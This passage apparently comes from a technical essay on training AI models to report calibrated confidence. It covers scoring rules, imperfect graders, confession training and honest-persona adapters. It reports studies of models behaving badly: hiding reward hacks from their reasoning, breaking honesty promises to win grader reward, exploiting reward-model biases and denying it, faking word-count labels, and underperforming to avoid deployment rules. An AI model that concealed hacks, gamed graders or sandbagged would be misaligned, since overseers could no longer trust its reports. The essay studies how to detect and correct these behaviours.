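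The repair is more expensive with several forecasters because any of them might be able to cause a failure, so each must stand to lose enough if one occurs. Shi and colleagues show that, with n forecasters, a principal-aligned mechanism can cost the principal on the order of n times as much as a mechanism without this protection. With the Brier repair, ten reviewers would need ten success payments. By contrast, a market that pays each forecaster only for improving on the previous forecast can limit its total cost no matter how many people take part. Shi and colleagues find a similar extra cost when the principal's preferences are uncertain or the forecasters can take only certain actions.

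In AI training, the reward is only a number, so ten success payments cost no more money than one, but they add noise. When p is 0.6, adding a success payment of 1 makes the variance of an honest reporter's reward 36 times as large, and none of the added variance helps it learn which probability to report. Where the task allows it, giving the reporter read-only access avoids the problem without adding this noise.

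Competition between reporters doesn't replace these precautions. When Hudson scores forecasters against each other, neither gains from an outcome that becomes easier for both to predict. But a forecaster that secretly breaks the program makes the outcome easier to predict only for itself. If it then reports 0 while its rival still reports 0.6, it beats the rival by 0.36.

### What happened when a penalty reached the reasoning

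Google encountered a leak of this general kind in training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for *reward hacks*, ways to earn the reward without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model therefore risked losing reward if it mentioned a hack in its reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61 per cent less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

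If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the fall in mentions.

The incident shows that training can change what a model discloses without changing the behaviour it should disclose. It is weaker evidence about confidence reports, because training did not reward the model's reasoning for accurate disclosure. This is the w = 0 case of the stake formula, where even a tiny stake pushes the report to its limit. A reward for accurate disclosure might have counteracted the penalty.

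A more direct experiment would add a known bonus for high confidence to several training runs and vary the Brier weight across them. If the formula describes training well, the reports should rise by about b/(2w) in each run. A much smaller rise would mean training hadn't reached the report with the highest expected reward, and a larger one might mean the designer had missed another incentive.

### Does a trained model pursue its reward?

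Whether a stake affects a model depends on how the model responds to incentives. The calculations so far assume that the policy maximizes reward. Researchers disagree about whether trained models actually do this or whether training only pushes them in that direction.

On one view, training can produce a single agent that considers the reward for everything it writes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests this might happen because a goal that applies in every context gets reinforced in more circumstances than a habit that helps in only one. An agent with such a goal might give a worse answer to improve the report's score, even if the designer had masked the two rewards from each other.

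The other view is that training strengthens whatever computations led to rewarded behaviour, which need not involve any idea of reward. Betley (2026) argues for describing models this way in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*. A cognitive pattern is a computation that influences the model's actions, often only in a particular context. Alex Turner gives the example of a robot that grabs trash whenever its trash detector activates. Similarly, a language model might have one habit for solving equations and another for writing 0.6 after a doubtful step, with nothing that weighs one against the other.

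Training could also produce something between the two. According to *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, mixing training objectives can produce general strategies or separate policies for separate conditions. The result depends on how easily the model can tell the conditions apart and how strong the pressure is to share circuitry. A confidence report usually follows a clear marker, which makes separate policies easier to learn, but the same network produces both the answer and the report.

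The two views also differ on which stakes matter. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that a reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its current actions. It would therefore have no reason to exaggerate to avoid retraining next month.

| Stake | Separate habits | Agent seeking reward for its current task | Agent with longer-term aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preference model rewards high confidence | Training gradually teaches exaggeration | Exaggerates if it believes this earns reward | Exaggerates if this serves its aims |
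| The developer releases the most confident version | No change within a version, but exaggerating versions get released | The same | May exaggerate to be released |
| Low confidence leads to retraining | No response | No response | May exaggerate to avoid retraining |

### The evidence for reward-seeking

A model that pursues high reward and one that pursues its developers' intentions behave alike when the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, told them apart by changing what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards one behaviour and the developer wants the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. If both copies follow the grader, their behaviour should move in opposite directions.

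The researchers first tested the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified whom the model was trained to please each time in short programming tasks. They then applied it to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

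In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table gives the share of attempts in which it did so.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task (%) | Believes the grader rewards honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 |

The late version was less honest than the early one when it believed that dishonesty would be rewarded, and more honest when it believed that honesty would be. The study didn't test confidence reports. If the same pattern held for them, a model that responds strongly to beliefs about its grader might be very well calibrated while it believes that a proper scoring rule applies, but might exaggerate its confidence once it believes that users or developers reward confidence.

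During training, o3 also became more likely to follow the grader on coding style across 14 coding evaluations, while its response to conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues also report that researchers at Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which suggests that the representation had helped it earn reward.

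The result doesn't seem to hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and didn't find the effect. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so the failed replication doesn't refute the o3 result, but it does mean we can't safely assume that this kind of training always produces a reward-seeker.

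### Why might training favour one model over the other?

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if training is varied enough.

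A simplified calculation shows why variety in the training environments could matter. Suppose a general reward-seeking pattern starts at one-thousandth the strength of each local habit, and training strengthens any pattern that is active throughout by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A habit active in only one of N equally common environments grows by a factor of e^(10/N).

| Number of environments | Growth of each local habit | Final strength of the general pattern compared with a local habit |
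|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 times | 0.001 |
| 2 | 148 times | 0.15 |
| 10 | 2.7 times | 8 |

The local habits stay stronger when there are only an answer and a report to learn, but the general pattern overtakes them when there are ten environments. This calculation assumes that an update in one environment strengthens the general pattern fully in all the others. According to a comment on *Physics of RL*, the argument requires this transfer.

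What a model learns also depends on its starting point. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which patterns that are already strong gain more from training. Two models trained with the same rewards from different starting points could therefore learn to respond to stakes differently. None of these models of training covers confidence reports, so a designer can't use them to predict how much a particular reporter will exaggerate.

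### How to tell an agent from a set of habits

The method of Højmark and colleagues could test whether a model's confidence reports depend on its beliefs about reward. A designer would fine-tune one copy of the model on documents claiming that graders reward accurate confidence while users prefer high confidence, and a second copy on documents claiming the reverse. If the first copy then reports honestly and the second exaggerates, with no further training on the reports, the reports depend on those beliefs. If neither copy's reports change, habit is a better explanation, provided that the documents changed what the models believe.

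That experiment wouldn't show whether the model plans across both outputs, because the report could respond to the grader while the answer didn't. To test for such planning, the designer should change the model's beliefs about the reward for the report and see whether the *answer* changes. Suppose a policy trained with masked rewards comes to believe that the Brier penalty has ten times the weight of a right answer. An agent maximizing the total would answer seriously only when its chance of success is above 0.9. Otherwise it would earn more by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting 0. A policy with separate habits would keep answering as before. Masked training never rewarded giving a wrong answer to improve the report's score, so if the policy started doing this when its belief changed, that would be strong evidence of planning.

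The speed of the response could also help distinguish an agent that values a badge from one with a learned habit. If a website announces that it has lowered the threshold for its "high confidence" badge from 0.9 to 0.8, an agent that values the badge could move its reports to the new threshold immediately, while a habit learned around 0.9 would persist until further training changed it.

A model may recognize any of these experiments as a test. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which a model says it should side with users because graders will reward that. They prefer synthetic documents to instructions in the prompt partly because of the risk that a model will recognize the test. They also treat reward-seeking as specific to a model and a kind of task, since a model might reason about graders when coding but follow habits in ordinary conversation. Designers should therefore test for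 reward-seeking on the tasks where they intend to rely on the confidence reports.

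## Does the report track success or the grader's verdict?

Separate rewards make a report honest only if the grader's verdict measures what the designer means by success. A scoring rule compares the report with that verdict, not directly with the truth, so the best report is the probability that the grader will approve the answer.

Suppose an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, and the grader passes 95 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. The chance that the grader passes this answer is

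0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.69

Under any strictly proper scoring rule, the reporter does best by reporting 0.69. A calibration check won't reveal the problem if the same grader supplies the verdicts, because the grader passes 69 per cent of the answers that get this report.

In general, let e₁ be the share of right answers that the grader fails, and e₀ the share of wrong answers that it passes. The best report is then

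e₀ + (1 − e₀ − e₁)p

which is 0.30 + 0.65p in the example. An answer that is certain to be wrong gets a report of 0.30, and one that is certain to be right gets 0.95. If the error rates are the same for all answers, the reports still rank answers correctly.

A grader can be accurate enough to train a model's answers but not its confidence reports. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs while reversing all the test results for randomly chosen groups of attempts. With 20 per cent of groups reversed, the model's average score was within one percentage point of the 89.0 per cent it reached with correct results, although the margin of error allows a loss of almost three points. Reversed groups push the policy in the wrong direction, but the groups that push it in the right direction outnumber them four to one.

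Grader errors distort a confidence report because its level matters as well as its direction. If the grader reverses 20 per cent of verdicts, the best report is 0.2 + 0.6p, where p is the chance that the answer is right. The best report is therefore 0.74 for an answer with a 0.9 chance of being right, and 0.26 for one with a 0.1 chance.

### When the policy learns to fool the grader

The grader's error rates rarely stay fixed during training, because the policy earns reward for wrong answers that pass. Suppose the policy in the first example finds a kind of answer that is right 10 per cent of the time but passes 90 per cent of the time. The policy earns the most reward by switching to these answers, and the reporter then earns the most by reporting 0.9. The chance of success has fallen from 0.6 to 0.1, while the best report has risen from 0.69 to 0.9. Separating the two rewards doesn't prevent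 this, because both depend on the same verdict.

Plesner and colleagues saw signs of this when they replaced the program that runs the tests with a language model that predicts the results. With a four-billion-parameter judge, the judge's scores kept rising while the policy's true score peaked at 70 per cent and then fell to 65. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score ended at 87 per cent, close to the 88 per cent reached with real tests. The result is only suggestive, because they ran each judge once and the judge's scores and the true scores came from different problems.

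*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) tested deliberate attempts to exploit a grader on 40 tasks. Optimizing against a sound grader produced a true score of 0.869. Against a fixed learned grader, the optimizer settled into exploiting the grader's mistakes within about 15 steps, and the true score stayed at 0.178. Refitting the learned grader on real outcomes during optimization raised the true score to 0.297, and it was still rising. These experiments did not train confidence reports, but a reporter scored on the learned grader's verdicts would have earned reward for reporting high confidence in the exploits.

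### Correcting for known error rates

If the designer knows the grader's error rates, a different payment can restore honest reporting. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, adapt a method from machine learning with mislabelled data. For the Brier penalty, let L₁ = (1 − q)² be the penalty the reporter should get if the answer is right, and L₀ = q² the penalty if it is wrong. The designer charges

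after a pass: [(1 − e₀)L₁ − e₁L₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

after a fail: [(1 − e₁)L₀ − e₀L₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

In the first example, a report of 0.60 receives a penalty of 0.145 after a pass and 0.452 after a fail. The grader passes the answer 69 per cent of the time, so the average penalty is 0.240, the same as with a perfect grader. A report of 0.69 now has an average penalty of 0.248, so the honest report of 0.60 is best again.

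The correction adds noise because it divides by 1 − e₀ − e₁. In the example this divisor is 0.65, and the variance of an honest reporter's penalty is about twice what it would be with a perfect grader. If the grader passed 85 per cent of wrong answers, the divisor would be 0.10 and the variance about 34 times as large. When the two error rates add up to 1, the verdict contains no information about the answer, and no correction is possible.

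The method also requires the grader's error rates to be the same for all the kinds of answer the reporter can tell apart. Suppose the grader passes half of well-written wrong answers and a tenth of clumsy ones, which averages 30 per cent if the two kinds are equally common. With the correction set for 30 per cent, the best report for an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right is 0.72 if it is well written and 0.48 if it is clumsy. The reports still average 0.6, but they are now higher for well-written answers that are no more likely to be right.

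Outdated error rates cause a worse problem if the policy is learning to fool the grader. The table assumes that the grader passes 95 per cent of right answers throughout training, and that the designer measured the error rates once, at the start.

| Stage of training | Success probability | Wrong answers that pass (%) | Best report, uncorrected | Best report, original correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
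| Start | 0.60 | 30 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 60 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| End | 0.30 | 90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

By the end, the outdated correction makes the report less accurate than no correction at all.

*Replication Markets* (2020) considered such scores for forecasts about scientific claims, and says the remaining challenge is to find a substitute for the truth whose error rates are known. Liu and Chen estimate these rates from how often two or three people give the same answer. This requires the people's errors to be independent given the truth. Three AI judges built from the same base model would probably misjudge the same answers, and the method would count their agreement as accuracy.

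A safer approach is to keep checking a sample of the policy's current answers with a more reliable method. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, 150 true labels for answers that the grader was currently selecting improved the grader more than 1,500 labels for random answers did. The designer could also skip the correction and score the reporter only on a random sample of reliably checked answers.

### A second output rewarded for honesty

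*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model to write a *confession* after its answer. The confession lists the objectives the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or conflicts. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty. A model that cheated on the task can therefore earn a reward for admitting it without losing the reward it got by cheating.

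The judge can make mistakes, so a model could in principle learn to fool it with a dishonest confession. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the confession reward. They imagine a coding problem where the model has a 10 per cent chance of writing a program that passes the tests and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the grader, so cheating is the better way to earn the task reward. The model may also have a 50 per cent chance of tricking the confession judge. But if it can write an honest confession that the judge verifies more than 50 per cent of the time, honesty earns more confession reward. This should often be possible, because a model that cheated can show how it did so, and checking one specific admission is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

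Under this argument, admitting is better only when the judge is more likely to accept an honest admission than a false denial. For a crude trick, the judge might accept an honest admission with probability 0.9 and a false denial with probability 0.5. For a subtle flaw that the judge can't understand even when the model points it out, the judge could be more likely to accept the denial. A proper scoring rule guarantees honesty when the verdict is correct, but confession training relies on an empirical claim about which statements the judge will accept. It also assumes that confessing has no downside for the model outside the reward.

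An experiment with word counts supports the claim. Barak and colleagues trained a model on writing tasks that specified the number of words in each sentence, and deliberately used a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. In one task, sentences had to alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence regardless of the actual count, such as "(12)" after an opening sentence of 11 words.

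As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the rules, while the accuracy of the model's confessions about such answers rose to nearly 100 per cent. In the example, the confession stated that the model had tried to label the sentences but had not met the required counts. The judge overlooked a false label but could apparently recognize the error once the confession pointed it out.

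Scoring a confidence report on the task judge's verdicts would have created the opposite incentive. The stated confidence that scored best would have risen as the false labels fooled the judge more often. The confession avoided this because it was rewarded for describing the answer correctly rather than for predicting the judge's mistake.

### Did training make the confessions more honest?

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, questioned whether OpenAI's results show an improvement in honesty, because the untrained model already confessed fairly well and nothing in the training tasks specifically encouraged it to lie when asked about its answer. Barak agreed that GPT-5-Thinking confesses well without training, and that the tests encouraged bad behaviour in the answer but weren't designed to encourage lying about it afterwards. Gabriel Wu, another member of the team, examined the untrained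 model's mistaken confessions and found none in which it had intentionally left something out.

If there were few lies to remove, something else must explain most of the gain. Marks first suspected that the model had learned the training judge's preferences. Wu replied that the tests used different tasks and a different judging question, namely whether the confession admitted one specific kind of bad behaviour. Marks accepted this and suggested that training had made the confessions more thorough. Wu thought this might be true but didn't rule out an improvement in honesty as well. He also noted that the training judge seemed to prefer longer confessions. False admissions rose slightly in some tests, which he said would be expected if longer confessions mention more possible faults.

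The comparison Barak and colleagues published in January fits this account. Training changed little when the model had behaved well. When it had behaved badly, the untrained model often wrote that it was unsure whether it had done so, while the trained model more often stated that it had failed an objective. Results seemed to get worse on one test, which covered deliberate underperformance. In most of those cases the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying models that scored above 50 per cent.

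Wu considered the word-count experiment better evidence of honesty because the model had learned to deceive the task judge without being told to. But the experiment lacks a control model trained on the same task with no reward for confessions. Wu expected such a model to confess much less accurately than the one rewarded for confessions, and Barak expected its accuracy to stay flat during training. Marks expected its accuracy not to fall and perhaps to rise, because in unpublished coding experiments he had not seen models become more secretive about cheating as they learned to cheat. If he is right, some of the rise in accuracy could have happened without confession training.

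### Does a special honest output help?

A model might learn to always tell the truth in one part of its output, even if it lies elsewhere. Reasoning models give some reason for hope, since they often mention in their private reasoning that they plan to cheat, then conceal it when they answer. In November 2025, Anthropic published tests of honesty training on a varied set of deliberately dishonest models, in which Marks's group tried to create such an output. They marked it with special tags, rewarded only honesty inside the tags, and in some versions trained the model to lie outside them on the same questions.

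None of these versions did better than training the model to be honest in general and adding the tags only when the model was used. The special output repeated the same lies as the ordinary answers. General training on honest self-reports raised the share of honest responses from 27 to 52 per cent across five new settings, three of which involved models trained to lie about a particular fact. Marks concluded that this kind of training works when it corrects lies the model would otherwise tell. Barak thought OpenAI's results gave some reason to believe that a special honest output could work too, and pointed out that confession training can run across all of a developer's ordinary reinforcement learning tasks.

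A more thorough separation has produced better results. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, put an "honest persona" in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model writes its answer and then switched on to review it. Training the adapter therefore can't change the answers, which removes the side effects on shared weights that masking allows.

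They tested it on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in a reward model and to deny doing so. For example, it added country populations to its answers because it had learned that the reward model rewarded them. Half of the test answers contained such exploits.

| Reviewer | Exploits detected (%) | Clean answers passed (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
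| The trained model itself | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| The original Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1 | 98.3 | 72.2 |
| The trained model with the honest persona | 96.6 | 95.3 | 96.0 |

The original Llama had no information about the invented biases, so it could only detect that some answers looked odd. The honest persona often named the bias, which suggests that it used knowledge inside the model. A version trained without examples of reward hacking also averaged 96.0 per cent.

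These results don't settle whether the separate persona is responsible, because the adapter also received honesty training. A fair comparison would train it on the same data written as ordinary follow-up questions. In one setup, Dietz and colleagues found that rewording the request to present the review as a user's demand rather than the persona's own reflection changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. They also warn that a reporter trained on reviews based only on the visible answer may learn to imitate an outside reviewer. To avoid this, they gave the model that wrote the training reviews extra information about what had caused each answer.

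### How an admission differs from a probability

Confessions work best for things the model knows it did. Barak and colleagues found that a model is more likely to miss a fault when it is confused than when it broke the rules on purpose. The honest persona was very poor at detecting made-up statistics unless its training included examples of them, perhaps because a model that invents a figure may not represent it as false. A confidence report is most useful in these cases, where the model doesn't know it is wrong but has some evidence that it might be.

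The two kinds of report also need different checks. A reader can check an admission such as "the first sentence does not have 12 words" by counting, but can't check a single confidence report of 0.7, only whether many such reports are calibrated.

An admission also contains less information about uncertainty. If a judge simply rewards correct statements about whether the answer met an objective, the model does best by reporting the more likely verdict, as under the zero-one score. A model that is 60 per cent sure it failed would therefore say that it failed, so the shift from "unsure" to a definite admission could leave some users worse off.

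A designer could combine the two by having the confession include a probability that each objective was met. In the word-count task, the model might give 0.98 for having described a new sport and 0.03 for having met the required counts. A word-counting program could then check the counts, and a proper scoring rule could be applied to the second number. For objectives that only a judge model can assess, the probability would again be a forecast of that judge's verdict.

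### When chance decides the outcome

Even a perfect grader gives noisy feedback when the outcome depends on chance. If a football team has a 0.7 chance of winning, the outcome is recorded as 1 or 0. Unlike grader error, this noise doesn't change the best report. Many such outcomes average about 0.7, so more data helps the reporter learn the right number. With a biased grader, more data only helps the reporter predict the grader's biased verdicts.

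Single outcomes can still mislead a reporter during training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where a forecast of 0.9 for heads gets a higher reward than the correct 0.5 whenever the coin lands heads.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* found that this kind of luck made training harmful in most of its experiments, and that the trained models rarely did better than one trained only to format its forecasts correctly.

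Some training algorithms also turn chance into a systematic error. Bereket and Leskovec found that GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation made their gene forecasts overconfident, and they explain how. Suppose a group of forecasts for the same event lies close to the true probability of 0.7. Under the Brier score, raising a forecast by 0.01 gains about 0.006 if the event happens and loses about 0.014 if it doesn't. The event happens 70 per cent of the time, so the gains and losses balance on average and the forecasts should not change.

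But the rewards in the group are also more spread out when the event doesn't happen, by the same ratio of 14 to 6, so dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss equal. The forecasts are now pushed up 70 per cent of the time and pushed down equally hard 30 per cent of the time, so they rise. The same happens at any probability above 0.5, and forecasts for less likely events fall towards 0.

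In simulations with known probabilities, Bereket and Leskovec found an ECE of 0.239 with ordinary GRPO and at most 0.005 with three methods that don't divide in this way. All four methods put about 75 per cent of forecasts on the correct side of 0.5, so a developer who checked only this accuracy would have missed the problem. The distortion matters most for confidence reports when a group contains several reports on the same finished answer, since they all share one verdict.

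Another remedy is to replace the single outcome with a less noisy target. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to forecast the winner of in-progress American football games. Rewarding it for the actual result failed because one result is a noisy target and because training damaged the model's written reasoning. They then changed the target to the share of past games won from similar situations, and kept the training signal away from the reasoning. When the model forecast without reasoning first, it was as well calibrated as the betting market.

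If teams won 70 of 100 past games from a similar situation, a forecast of 0.7 scored against that win rate has no penalty, and a forecast of 0.9 has a penalty of 0.04. Scored against single results, the forecast of 0.9 would have done better in 70 per cent of the games. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, points out that targets based on groups of similar situations still contain noise. The standard error of the target is about 0.05 with 100 independent past games and about 0.14 with 10. The target can also be wrong on average if the past situations differ from the current one in ways that affect the chance of winning.

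Single outcomes are sometimes enough to train calibrated forecasts. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions, each with one real-world result. Its forecasts became much better calibrated and at least as accurate as those of o1, then one of OpenAI's leading models. The failure in football therefore doesn't rule out using a proper score on single outcomes. The training algorithm and the amount of data may matter as much as the noise.
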